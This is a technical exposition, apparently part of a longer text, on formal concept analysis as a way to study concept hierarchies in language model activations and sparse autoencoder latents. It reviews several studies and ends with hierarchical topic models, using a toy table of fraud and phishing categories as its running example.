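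| Extent | Intent | Possible name |
|---|---|---|
| All four objects | Money | Scheme for money |
| Phishing email, fake invoice, investment scam | Money, deception | Fraud |
| Phishing email | Money, deception, impersonation | Phishing |
| Ransomware request | Money, malware | Ransomware |
| No objects | All four attributes | None |

The names are not part of the method, and people have to add them afterwards.

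One concept is below another if its extent lies inside the other's or, equivalently, if its intent contains the other's. More specific concepts therefore have fewer objects and more attributes. "Scheme for money" is at the top of this lattice, with fraud and ransomware directly below it. Phishing is below fraud. The empty concept is at the bottom, directly below phishing and ransomware.

The meet of two concepts is their most general shared specialisation, and the join is their most specific shared generalisation. For concepts $(X_1, Y_1)$ and $(X_2, Y_2)$, they are

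$$\text{meet} = \big(X_1 \cap X_2,\; (X_1 \cap X_2)'\big), \qquad \text{join} = \big((Y_1 \cap Y_2)',\; Y_1 \cap Y_2\big).$$

The meet contains the objects that belong to both concepts, and these objects must have all the attributes of both. The join keeps only the attributes that the concepts share. Fraud and ransomware have no objects in common in this table, so their meet is the empty concept. Phishing and ransomware share only the attribute "money", so their join is "scheme for money". That join also contains the fake invoice and the investment scam, which belong to neither phishing nor ransomware, so a join can contain more objects than the two concepts combined.

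### How the choice of table shapes the lattice

The table above gives phishing only one parent. If we add a fifth attribute, "computer", to the phishing email and the ransomware request, these two objects share money and computer, which gives a new concept, computer crime. The lattice then has six concepts, and phishing is directly below both fraud and computer crime, which a tree cannot represent because it allows each concept only one parent.

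Missing attributes can also hide a distinction. The fake invoice and the investment scam have identical rows, so no concept contains one without the other. An attribute such as "promise of profit" would separate them.

The table also yields rules about attributes. Every object with impersonation also has deception, so "impersonation implies deception" holds in this table. The rule would fail if we added a parody account that openly imitates a politician. The rules and the lattice describe only the chosen examples, so a developer who wanted to use them for detection would need a table that also covers harmless cases.

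Formal concept analysis doesn't limit the shape of the lattice, either. *Rough concepts* (2019) includes the theorem that every complete lattice is the concept lattice of some table. (A lattice is complete if every collection of its concepts has a meet and a join, which is true of every finite lattice.) Being able to derive a concept lattice from a model therefore tells us nothing about the model. It is more useful to ask who or what filled in the table and whether the entries are right.

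### Tables from a model's predictions

A language model can be used to fill in the table by completing sentences. Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, did this with BERT, a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. They wrote patterns such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___", put an object or an attribute in one gap, and read off the probability of each candidate for the other.

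They used three differently worded patterns for each subject and took either the average or the highest probability $p$. These probabilities can be tiny, so they applied a logarithm and rescaled the results. An object counts as having an attribute if

$$\frac{\log p - \min \log p}{\max \log p - \min \log p} > \alpha,$$

where the minimum and maximum are over the whole table. If the probabilities range from one in 100 million to one in ten, for example, a probability of one in 1,000 becomes 5/7, or about 0.71. It passes a threshold $\alpha$ of 0.6, which was close to the best value in their tests.

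Xiong and Staab compared these tables with three they had assembled from other sources, which list the official languages of 165 regions, the behaviour of 354 animals, and the symptoms of 122 diseases. Their baseline measured the distance between BERT's last-layer vectors for the object and the attribute.

The method worked well for languages. With the standard-sized BERT and the highest of the three probabilities, the correct answer came first in 75% of cases, compared with 25% for the baseline. For animals, the correct answer came first in only about 8% of cases and was among the first ten about half the time.

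They also tested whether the tables assigned objects to the right concepts. An object belongs to a concept only if it has all of the concept's attributes. The table below gives F1 and mean average precision, which measures how consistently correct answers rank above wrong ones. The fill-in results use the highest probability across patterns.

| Subject and model | Share of entries filled in | F1: fill-in | F1: baseline | Average precision: fill-in | Average precision: baseline |
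|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages, large BERT | 2.6% | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Animals, distilled BERT | 40.3% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Diseases, BioBERT | 6.8% | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The animal result is weaker than its F1 suggests. The fill-in method's average precision on animals was between 0.38 and 0.42 in every model, while a random ranking would score roughly 0.40, the share of entries that are filled in. With BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical texts, the baseline had a slightly higher F1 on animals than the fill-in method. For diseases, the ordinary BERT models scored close to zero and only BioBERT did reasonably well, so the method depends on the relevant facts appearing often enough in the model's training data.

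The language lattice included a concept for regions where people speak both German and French, with Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium among its members. English has no common word for such regions, so a method that starts from a list of known concepts could miss them. Finding unnamed combinations could matter for harmful behaviour that combines familiar elements in an unfamiliar way. But the method can only combine attributes that people supply, which here were the languages.

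Xiong and Staab also prove that the correct table can, in principle, be learned from text. They assume that every sentence states a true fact by filling a pattern with an object and one of its attributes. Counting how often each object appears in a sentence with each attribute is then enough to learn the table. The proof supports a simple explanation based on word co-occurrence, similar to the one Nava and Wyart propose for the geometry of word vectors.

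These experiments tested BERT's predictions, and a model can give correct answers about animals without arranging its activations as a lattice. The method also suits masked models better than models such as GPT, which predict only the next word, so the gap would have to come at the end of the sentence.

### Attributes as boundaries in activation space

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, makes a claim about the activations themselves. Park and colleagues had treated "animal" as a set of tokens with a vector of its own. Here a concept is instead a set of attributes, such as having feathers and laying eggs, and each attribute $m$ has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$. An object with activation $v$ has the attribute if

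$$v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m.$$

The activations that satisfy this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces overlap.

Suppose the directions for deception and impersonation are at right angles, and both thresholds are 1. A fake invoice that scores 2 for deception and 0 for impersonation falls inside the region for deception, and so does a phishing email that scores 2 and 3. If we also require impersonation, the region shrinks and only the phishing email remains. Each added attribute can only remove objects, as in the table of schemes.

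Boundaries are rarely this clean in practice, so Xiong replaces the yes-or-no rule with a probability,

$$P(m \mid v) = \sigma\big(\alpha (v \cdot d_m - \tau_m)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $\alpha$ now controls how sharp the boundary is. Counting an attribute as present whenever this probability reaches a chosen level $\delta$ gives an ordinary table again. Xiong's main theorem is that the concepts derived from this table form a complete lattice.

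The theorem is correct, but it would also hold for random activations, random directions and any choice of $\delta$, because each of these produces a table. Xiong acknowledges in the proof that once the table is fixed, the rest is a standard result of formal concept analysis. The theorem is therefore not evidence that language models contain a lattice. That evidence has to come from experiments that compare the table with facts about the world.

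### The match with WordNet

Xiong took concepts from five parts of WordNet, ranging in size from 1,009 events to 7,704 plants. WordNet does not list attributes, so OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed 60 to 184 attributes for each part and decided which concepts had them. Each concept's vector came from the last layer of the tested model and was averaged over tokens and synonyms, such as "alsatian" for "German shepherd".

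Each attribute's direction came from linear discriminant analysis. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average vectors of concepts with and without the attribute, and $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ describe how the two groups vary, the direction is

$$d_m = (\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_- + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $I$ is here the identity matrix and $\lambda$ a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The direction runs from one average towards the other but gives less weight to directions in which the groups vary a lot. The threshold is halfway between the groups' average scores.

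To decide whether concept $A$ falls under concept $B$, Xiong compares their profiles. The profile $\pi_A$ lists $A$'s scores for all the attributes, rescaled so that the list has length 1 as a vector. The inclusion score is

$$\text{Incl}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\, \sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}, \qquad \phi(x) = \log(1 + e^x).$$

The score for including $A$ in $B$ is a weighted average of how strongly $A$ has each attribute, with more weight on attributes that are strong in $B$. "Eagle" should score well for inclusion in "bird" because eagles have the attributes typical of birds.

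The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. The "average" baseline uses the average vectors of examples instead of the fitted directions.

| Part of WordNet | Attributes: fitted directions | Attributes: average | Inclusion: fitted directions | Inclusion: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
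| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

A random baseline scored between 45% and 50% on attributes and between 33% and 50% on inclusion. Google's Gemma 7B had the highest attribute score, 83.2% on both animals and plants, and Llama had the highest inclusion score, 77.1% on animals. The fitted directions scored higher than the averages in every test except Mistral 7B's inclusion test on plants, where they scored 57.1% and the average scored 60.5%. Larger Llama models did somewhat better on physical subjects and much better on abstract ones.

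These results show that the attributes GPT-4o assigned are related to the positions of concepts in other models. They are weaker evidence for an ordering of the concepts, partly because the inclusion score hardly varies. With 100 attributes and a profile of length 1, a typical entry is about 0.1 or −0.1. If half the entries are positive and half are negative, a concept scores 0.502 for inclusion in itself and 0.498 for inclusion in a concept with the opposite profile. The score may still rank pairs correctly, but it is not a degree of inclusion, and the F1 results depend on a cutoff that Xiong does not state.

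Xiong also tests each pair of concepts separately, and does not check whether the predicted links are transitive, as WordNet's are, or whether the method ever places two different concepts under each other.

Even a perfect match would not distinguish a lattice from a tree. The animal part of WordNet has 7,473 links between 7,342 concepts, only 132 more than a tree of that size would have. Any tree becomes a lattice if we add an empty concept at the bottom, so a model whose hierarchy is purely a tree could do almost as well on this test.

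### Labels, shared words and missing controls

GPT-4o probably represented terriers as dogs when it labelled their attributes, and may have given them the attributes of dogs in general. The labels would then contain much of the hierarchy, and directions fitted to them in the tested model would reproduce it. For the directions to work, the tested model must still arrange concepts in a way that fits the labels, but the experiment doesn't show that it uses these attributes to organise them.

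Fitted directions can also match the labels without capturing a real pattern. Llama's activations contain 4,096 numbers, and there are only 1,009 event concepts. With more dimensions than points, some flat boundary will almost always reproduce any set of labels, even a random one. Good results are therefore evidence only on concepts not used in the fitting. Xiong mentions a training set but does not describe how it was separated from the test concepts. Related concepts often share words, as "German shepherd" and "shepherd dog" do, so a test concept may closely resemble one used in training.

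A common control is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), probes were significantly less accurate with random labels than with real ones on all five tasks, which suggests that the probes trained on real labels had found information in the model's vectors. Xiong does not describe this control or compare the results with word2vec, although Nava and Wyart found a similar hierarchical geometry in word2vec.

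Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) ran a much stricter test in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, also on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They describe an earlier experiment on BERT that shows why this matters. Probes recognised pairs of specific and general words with over 90% accuracy when only the general word was new, but accuracy fell below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new.

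Cao and colleagues therefore let no word appear in both training and test pairs, even in a different form such as the plural. They took nouns from articles in which annotators had marked each word's WordNet sense, and left out pairs from the same sentence. The probe had to choose among six relations, such as general to specific, part to whole and opposite, plus "unrelated". It scored each relation $r$ by

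$$e_w^\top W_r\, e_v,$$

where $e_w$ and $e_v$ are the two words' vectors and $W_r$ is a matrix learned for that relation. The researchers then trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted its score.

For pairs such as robin and bird, Llama's F1 was 0.25 above the random control, compared with 0.12 for fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. The researchers also counted how often the probe was right in both directions, identifying bird as the general concept for robin and robin as a specific kind of bird. On this measure, Llama was only 0.18 above the control.

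The probe was trained only on direct links, so indirect pairs such as robin and animal tested whether the relation carries over from one link to the next. The probe's average advantage over the control on these pairs was 0.15. This advantage shrank as the number of links grew, and at nine links the probe did worse than the control. FastText scored below the control on average.

These figures can't be compared with Xiong's F1 scores, because the task is harder and the control has already been subtracted. But they do measure the properties that an ordering needs, and a single rule for "is a kind of" seems to recover the hierarchy only weakly from Llama's last layer. The rule could still miss an ordering that takes a different form in each subject, as Sakata and colleagues' results for the middle layers would suggest.

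### The meet of dog and wolf

Xiong tested meets and joins separately, and defined the meet of two concepts as the region that satisfies all the attributes of both, which agrees with formal concept analysis. For example, if birds fly and predators hunt, their meet contains the animals that do both, which are birds of prey.

The formulas in the experiments are the wrong way round for profiles of attributes. For each attribute, the meet's profile has the minimum of the two concepts' scores, and the join's profile has the maximum. But the minimum keeps only what the two concepts share, as a join should, and the maximum collects the attributes of both, as a meet should. Suppose "bird" scores 0.9 for flying and 0.1 for hunting, and "predator" scores 0.1 and 0.9. The minimum is 0.1 for both attributes, which describes an animal that neither flies nor hunts. The maximum is 0.9 for both, which describes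 a bird of prey. The minimum would suit the meet if the scores were degrees of membership, because an animal belongs to both concepts only as much as it belongs to the one it fits less well.

Xiong lists the ten highest-ranked words for several meets and joins. The list for the meet of dog and wolf includes "dog", "hound", "puppy", "terrier" and "beagle". A terrier is a dog but not a wolf, so it does not belong to the meet. Only hybrids do, and the list contains no word for one. The list for the meet of horse and zebra similarly includes "pony" and "foal". Xiong regards these lists as evidence for the lattice, but they look more like lists of words related to one of the two animals.

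The lists for joins are better. The join of dog and wolf includes "canine", "mammal" and "animal", which cover both. But it also includes "pet", and the join of horse and zebra includes "stallion". Since a maximum should favour specific concepts, the formula does not explain why the general words rank highly.

A larger test used 200 pairs of concepts from each part of WordNet, and Xiong's method ranked the correct meets and joins higher than the baselines did. But every pair had to have at least one shared descendant, and in a tree two concepts share a descendant only if one is above the other, as with dog and terrier. The animal hierarchy is so close to a tree that most of its pairs were probably of this kind, unless the sampling excluded them. The join of such a pair is the more general concept. A more informative test would use concepts that overlap without either containing the other,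 such as fraud and computer crime, and check whether phishing ranks above frauds that involve no computer.

The method could be tested on such pairs with any table of suitable attributes, including attributes that people have not named. For example, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines a lattice whose attributes are the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

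## Concept lattices built from learned features

The table behind a concept lattice can also come from a sparse autoencoder. Each row is an input, each column is a latent, and a mark means the latent is active on that input. Nobody has to name the attributes, so the lattice could contain concepts that people have not thought of. In a test on 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, the resulting order rarely matched a human hierarchy, but a small part of it made sense.

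The idea is older than language models. Endres and Földiák (2008), in *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis*, used pictures as the objects and cells in a monkey's visual cortex as the attributes. In one lattice, built from 12 cells and 600 pictures, one concept was below both a group of faces and a group of roundish things. When Endres and Földiák randomly reassigned the pictures to the recorded responses, the lattice kept its shape, but an observer could no longer name its concepts. Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, later built lattices from the last hidden layer of image classifiers.

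### Latents as sets of inputs

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* applies the method to sparse autoencoders. The algebra is the same as Xiong's, but latents replace the attributes that GPT-4o proposed. The paper treats each latent as the set of inputs that activate it. For a set of inputs $C$ and a set of latents $M$, the earlier derivation maps become $f(C)$, the latents that are active on all of $C$, and $g(M)$, the inputs that activate every latent in $M$. Applying $f$ and then $g$ gives the closure of $C$, $g(f(C))$, which is the smallest set of inputs containing $C$ that the latents can describe.

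Suppose $C$ is a set of phishing emails, and the only latents active on all of them are those for money, deception and impersonation. The closure then contains every input that activates all three, such as a script for a phone call in which a stranger pretends to be a grandchild who needs cash. No combination of active latents covers all the phishing emails without also covering this script.

If the closure equals $C$, the latents describe the concept exactly. If no latent is active on all of $C$, the closure is the set of all inputs. This happens easily, because a latent that is inactive on even one email in $C$ is excluded from the description.

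### When latents can isolate a concept

Closure depends on the latents an autoencoder has learned. *A Geometric View* also proves what would be possible if we could choose the latents freely. In an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Whether such latents can isolate a concept depends on its convex hull, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the concept's points.

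Let $X$ be the set of all inputs. A single latent can be active on all of $C$ and on nothing else exactly when

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(X \setminus C)} = \varnothing,$$

where the bar adds the edge of the region. In other words, the rubber band around the concept must not touch the one around everything else. If the two areas are apart, we can find their closest pair of points and put the boundary halfway between them.

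Several latents can isolate the concept together, if we require all of them to be active, under a weaker condition:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{X \setminus C} = \varnothing.$$

Now the rubber band around the concept only has to exclude the other inputs themselves, and each latent can cut off some of them. Suppose phishing forms a cluster with other frauds on every side. No single boundary isolates it, but four boundaries can box it in. The frauds other than phishing form a ring, however, and the rubber band around a ring contains whatever is in the middle. No combination of active latents can isolate them. (A monitor could still do so by checking that a phishing latent is inactive, which the theorem doesn't allow for.)

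These results describe which latents could exist, but training may not find them. In an experiment with eight artificial clusters, the best single latent for a surrounded cluster had an F1 of 0.405, and a combination of seven reached 0.887. On photographs of tench, a fish, combining five latents raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768.

The theorems don't cover autoencoders that keep only the $K$ strongest latents, because stronger latents can push another out of the top $K$. Its region can then have several separate pieces and a more complicated edge. This can help, since for 12 of the 15 real concepts in the study (ten kinds of photograph and five review ratings), a single latent in an autoencoder of this type got the best score of all.

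### A hierarchy from data that has none

The researchers also trained autoencoders on twelve partly overlapping clusters of points in a plane. No cluster was a special case of another, yet the closures arranged them into parents and children. The closure of a cluster near the centre covered 92% to 95% of its outer neighbours, while the closure of an outer cluster covered only 70% to 73% of its inner neighbours.

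The paper attributes this to a directional bias in the latents, and a simplified case shows how it could arise. Suppose one cluster lies between 1 and 2 units from the centre, and another lies between 2 and 3 units out in the same direction. A latent that points outward is active beyond some distance, so if it is active on all of the inner cluster, it is also active on all of the outer one. The reverse does not hold, because a latent that is active only beyond 1.9 units covers the outer cluster but misses most of the inner one, so the two clusters behave as a parent and child would.

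The false hierarchy also leads to wrong labels. For each cluster, the researchers picked the best combination of latents and named it after the cluster it matched most closely. The name was wrong for at least 80% of the apparent parents but less than 5% of the apparent children.

### Letters and prefixes in Gemma 2 2B

For the test on a language model, the researchers used the 168,964 tokens in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. The nested concepts again came from spelling, such as "st" within "s". The 36 autoencoders came from SAEBench and had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 18 to 694.

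Exact closure did not work on this data because, in 96% of the nested pairs, the larger concept had no usable latent that was active on all of its tokens. The researchers therefore relaxed the definition so that a latent covers a concept if it is active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. Intersecting all the covering latents also failed, because they miss different tokens. For example, if three latents each miss a different 20% of a concept's tokens, all three are active together on only 40% of them. The researchers instead used only the smallest covering latent, the one active on the fewest tokens, and called its set of tokens the concept's node. A concept has no usable node if no latent covers it, or if the smallest one that does is active on more than half of all tokens.

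They relaxed inclusion between sets in the same way, so inclusion is no longer transitive. If 70% of A lies in B and 70% of B lies in C, A can still lie entirely outside C. The order they tested therefore only approximates a lattice, and the theorems about closure do not apply to it.

Across all autoencoders and letters, only 5% of the nodes matched their letter. The most common kind of node contained nearly all the tokens starting with its letter but was 2.7 times as large as that set. The node for "b", for instance, also included "getBean" and "listBox". Many of the additional tokens had the letter second, so these latents seem to represent something like "this letter near the start". A linear probe identified first letters with 95.8% accuracy, so the activations did contain this information.

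The researchers then compared the nodes of nested human concepts, such as "st" and "s", in 58,104 cases (1,614 pairs in each autoencoder).

| Relation between the two nodes | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The smaller concept's node lies strictly inside the larger one's | 0.8% |
| Both concepts have the same node | 39.4% |
| Neither node lies inside the other | 29.3% |
| The order is reversed | 0.4% |
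| The larger concept has no usable node | 30.1% |

In one autoencoder, "wa" and "w" shared a node because "wa" had no smaller latent of its own. The prefix "tw" ended up under "w" instead of "t". Its tokens have both letters near the start, so both letters' latents cover them, and the latent for "w" was smaller. Chance does not explain such cases. Replacing the prefixes with random subsets of the same letter's tokens reduced the share of pairs in which neither node was inside the other from 27% to 1.4%.

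When the larger concept had a node, the smaller concept lay inside it in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the kind of pair. The figure of 0.8% is low because there was usually no separate, smaller latent in the right place, rather than because general latents usually miss specific cases.

Fraud and phishing may be more like the study's word lists, such as weekdays and months within "time". For these lists, 12% of pairs were properly nested, far more than for spelling. But in 60% of cases neither node lay inside the other, compared with 13% for random subsets.

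### From latents back to human concepts

The results look better if we start with the latents. For each latent (the child), the researchers found the smallest other latent that was active on at least 70% of the child's tokens, and called it the upper latent. Claude Haiku 5.5 then used examples to write a short rule for each latent in the pair, and applied both rules to new tokens. A pair counted as general and specific if the child's tokens fit the upper latent's rule and the upper latent's other tokens did not fit the child's rule.

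| Share of tokens on which the upper latent is active | Pairs tested | General-specific pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1% to 10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

In one successful case, latents for Reuters and CNN both had an upper latent for news media. Pairs with a random upper latent of the same size never passed. The encoder directions of children and their upper latents were nearly at right angles, so the outward bias from the artificial clusters is an unlikely explanation. But with only 40 pairs, the true share of pairs that pass could plausibly be from about 55% to 85%.

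The 70% success rate applies to a minority of latents, because 87% of children had an upper latent active on more than 10% of tokens. If the rates in the table hold generally, at most about 12% of all links are true general-specific pairs ($0.87 \times 3\% + 0.13 \times 70\%$). A developer who wanted a hierarchy without labels could keep only the links with a specific upper latent. This would discard most of the order, but the remaining links would be much more reliable.

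These results are compatible with the poor match for human concepts because the two tests measure different things. Matching "tw" requires the autoencoder to have a latent for a group that a person chose in advance, and training may not have favored creating one. Describing an existing latent is easier, since a language model can put almost any coherent set of tokens into words. So even if some latents form a sensible hierarchy, it may not include a concept that a monitor needs, such as phishing.

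### Absorption as overlap

The study found 7,067 absorbing latents, each of which took over part of a parent latent's role, and none stood below its parent in the lattice. In 99.99% of cases the two were incomparable, meaning that neither latent's set of tokens contained the other's. Researchers usually describe the absorbing latent as a child of the other, so we might expect it to stand below.

Part of this result follows from absorption, as the earlier table of four schemes can show. If the columns are latents and the impersonation latent has absorbed the deception latent's direction, the deception latent stops activating on the phishing email, and the table loses the mark for that pair.

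| | Money | Deception | Impersonation | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | × | | × | |
| Fake invoice | × | × | | |
| Investment scam | × | × | | |
| Ransomware request | × | | | × |

The lattice still has five concepts, but two of them have changed.

| Concept | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud: objects | Phishing email, fake invoice, investment scam | Fake invoice, investment scam |
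| Fraud: attributes | Money, deception | Money, deception |
| Phishing: objects | Phishing email | Phishing email |
| Phishing: attributes | Money, deception, impersonation | Money, impersonation |
| Directly above phishing | Fraud | Scheme for money |

Phishing is now beside fraud in the order instead of below it, even though it is still a kind of fraud. The impersonation latent was below the deception latent, and the two are now incomparable. Absorption can therefore remove a true child from its parent's set, so the 99.99% figure does not refute the usual account.

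The other inputs that activate the absorbing latents are better evidence. About half of the tokens these latents were active on did not start with the letter in question. In one autoencoder, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with "s", and another latent absorbed 306 of them. The absorbing latent was active on 4,379 tokens, only 56% of which start with "s". The rest contain "st" elsewhere, as "RestController" does, so the latent's concept overlaps with "starts with s" but is not a special case of it.

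Adding the earlier parody account to the original table gives the same result without deleting anything, because the account activates the impersonation latent but not the deception latent. Many absorbing latents activate on a word and its translations, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor", and only some of these words start with the letter in question.

This makes the gaps in a flat feature list harder to fix. If a latent for gift cards has absorbed part of the fraud direction, adding it to the list would catch some missed frauds but also flag ordinary shoppers. There may also be many such latents. In one autoencoder with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents on average, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

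In autoencoders that keep only the $K$ strongest latents, the parent often has a positive score on the tokens it misses but is dropped because $K$ other latents are stronger. With $K = 20$, its score was positive on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a child was active. Using the scores from before this selection might recover some of the misses, although the parent often ranked hundreds of places below the cutoff.

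The lattice provides a way to check for absorption. A latent labeled "fraud" should be active whenever a latent for some kind of fraud is, and any exceptions need explaining. However, simply counting overlaps identified absorption just as well. Absorption explained only 19% of the tokens that the nodes for first letters missed. In some other cases, such as Indonesian verbs, the model itself represented the first letter only weakly.

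### The number of concepts

An autoencoder with $d$ latents can produce up to $2^d$ concepts. With ten latents, ten inputs are enough to reach this limit of 1,024 if each input leaves a different latent inactive and activates the other nine. Sparsity reduces the number of concepts, because inputs with few active latents share fewer combinations. But 40 latents active on a single token still have about a trillion subsets, each of which could in principle belong to a different concept.

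Hirth and Hanika measured how concept lattices grow with the number of neurons in five image classifiers. Lattices from 16 neurons had 5,200 to 6,573 concepts, and lattices from 32 neurons had 150,884 to 198,152. When they also counted a neuron's inactivity as an attribute, the largest lattice had 3.8 million concepts. Even predicting a lattice's size is hard. *On formal concepts of random formal contexts* (2021) explains that counting the concepts is #P-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every table. The paper also proves that the average number of concepts in random tables grows faster than any polynomial.

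We often don't need to build the whole lattice. We can compute the closure of a set of phishing emails directly from the table, and Hirth and Hanika note that we can do the same for rules such as "impersonation implies deception". Another compact summary lists only the concepts that are not meets of other concepts. These never outnumber the attributes, and their meets give all the other concepts. In the original table of schemes, they are fraud, phishing and ransomware.

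When a developer does want a lattice to inspect, *On interestingness measures of formal concepts* (2016) describes several ways to reduce it. One can simplify the table first, or start at the top of the lattice and stop when concepts fall below a threshold, such as a minimum number of objects. One can also rank the concepts by a measure of their importance. A prominent one, which *Enhancing Actionable Formal Concept Identification with Base-Equivalent Conceptual-Relevance* (2023) illustrates on shopping data, is the stability index:

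$$\sigma(A, B) = \frac{|\{S \subseteq A : S' = B\}|}{2^{|A|}}.$$

Stability is the share of subsets of the extent $A$ that have exactly the attributes $B$ in common. In the original table, fraud has three objects and therefore eight subsets. All except the empty set and the phishing email alone have exactly money and deception in common, so fraud has a stability of 6/8, or 0.75. Phishing has one object and a stability of 0.5.

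A stable concept depends less on which examples happen to be in the table. But calculating stability for a large lattice can take much longer than building the lattice, according to *On mining complex sequential data by means of FCA and pattern structures* (2015). Pruning also has a drawback for oversight, because a new kind of attack may appear in only a few inputs, and a rule that favours large or stable concepts would tend to remove the concept that captures it.

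### Sensitivity to thresholds

A lattice needs yes-or-no entries, so someone has to decide how active a latent must be to count as active. In the earlier example of partial absorption, the parent latent had a strength of 0.22 when the child was present. A threshold of zero would place the child below the parent in the lattice, but a threshold of 0.5 would count the parent as inactive and remove the link.

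The choice had large effects in Hirth and Hanika's experiments. They replaced each neuron's value with a yes or no and tested whether a simple classifier using only these entries gave the same answers as the original network. For one network the two agreed on 96% of images, but for two others they almost never agreed. The failures were in networks whose neurons cannot have negative values, which made it hard to separate high values from low ones. Latents in sparse autoencoders can't be negative either. Most of them are exactly zero on any given input, so zero is a more natural threshold for them, but it treats very weak activity the same as strong activity.

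One solution is to use several thresholds at once. Endres, Földiák and Priss (2010), in *An application of formal concept analysis to semantic neural decoding*, gave each monkey neuron three attributes, one each for a probability above 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 that it had responded strongly. Cartoon faces stayed near the top of the lattice and monkey faces near the bottom, so this order did not depend on a single cutoff. However, tripling the number of attributes makes the lattice larger. *A Geometric View* set its 70% rule for inclusion by hand and only partly checked how much the rule affected the results.

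### What a tree leaves out

The latents for "t" and "w" may both be active on "tw", but a tree would have to place it under only one of the two letters. A lattice can place it under both, as it can place phishing under both fraud and computer crime. Among two-letter prefixes, 96% lay in the node of their first letter and 44% in the node of their second.

The lattice also has nodes for combinations that no single latent represents. None of the 36 autoencoders had a latent that matched tokens with both a leading space and a capital letter (an F1 above 0.7), but in 36% of them the meet of the nodes for the two properties matched these tokens. For combinations of a first letter with one of these properties, the meet matched in only 7% of cases, mainly because one of the two nodes was already a poor match for its own property.

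Meets can also reveal concepts that nobody was looking for. The researchers examined 120 pairs of latents that were active together at least five times as often as chance predicts. For 31% of the pairs, a short rule described the shared tokens well. One latent covered forms of the word "add" and another covered verbs for arranging and sorting. Their meet contained verbs for adding, inserting, attaching and removing. But six of the meets had no recognisable pattern, including one whose latents were active together 18 times as often as chance predicts. A monitor therefore could not rely on a combination just because it occurs often.

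## Topic hierarchies for finding unlisted behaviours

Developers can only build monitors for harms they have thought of. To find others, they can sort large numbers of conversations into topics and look for anything unexpected. A hierarchy makes this manageable, because a reviewer can start with a few dozen broad topics and open only the suspicious ones. Anthropic has found organised misuse this way. But reviewers can easily miss a harm that appears in only a few conversations if those conversations are grouped under a large, otherwise harmless topic.

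### Topic models and hierarchical LDA

A topic model finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, so a banking topic might give high probabilities to "account", "transfer" and "loan". In the standard version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), each document is a mixture of topics. For example, 60% of the words in a phishing email might come from the banking topic and 40% from a topic about passwords. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and the method then estimates which topics and mixtures best explain the words, without labels.

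LDA's topics form a flat list, while hierarchical LDA (Blei, Griffiths, Jordan and Tenenbaum, 2003) arranges topics in a tree. *The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies* (Blei, Griffiths and Jordan, 2007) later removed the limit on the tree's depth. Each document follows a single path down from the root and draws its words only from the topics on that path. A phishing email's path might lead from common English words to words about money, and then to words about stolen passwords.

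The rule for choosing paths is the nested Chinese restaurant process. It is named after an imaginary restaurant where new customers prefer tables that already have many people. Here the customers are documents and the tables are branches. If $n$ documents have already passed a fork, and $n_i$ of them took branch $i$, the probabilities for the next document are

$$P(\text{branch } i) = \frac{n_i}{n + \gamma}, \qquad P(\text{new branch}) = \frac{\gamma}{n + \gamma},$$

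where the concentration parameter $\gamma$ controls how readily new branches open. Suppose nine documents have passed the root, six on one branch and three on the other, and $\gamma$ is 1. The tenth joins the six with probability 0.6, joins the three with probability 0.3, and opens a new branch with probability 0.1.

The same rule then assigns the document to a branch one level down, counting only the documents already on the branch it joined. The probability of a new branch there is 1/7 if it joined the branch with six documents and 1/4 if it joined the branch with three. The probability that it starts a new branch at either level is $0.1 + 0.6 \times \frac{1}{7} + 0.3 \times \frac{1}{4}$, or about 0.26.

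The method then multiplies these probabilities by how well the document's words fit each path. It repeatedly reassigns all the documents to find a tree that explains the whole collection well. General words end up near the top because every document shares the root. In a tree built from 536 abstracts in a computer science journal, the root topic contained words such as "the" and "of". The next level separated fields such as databases, algorithms and networking, and the level below divided them further.

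Every document that reaches a child topic in such a tree has also passed through its parent, so the documents are nested. The design guarantees this, as it does in H-SAE and Tree SAE, so the nesting isn't evidence that the parent is a more general concept. A parent topic holds the vocabulary that the documents below it share and does not summarise its children. The single path also prevents phishing from falling under both fraud and computer crime.

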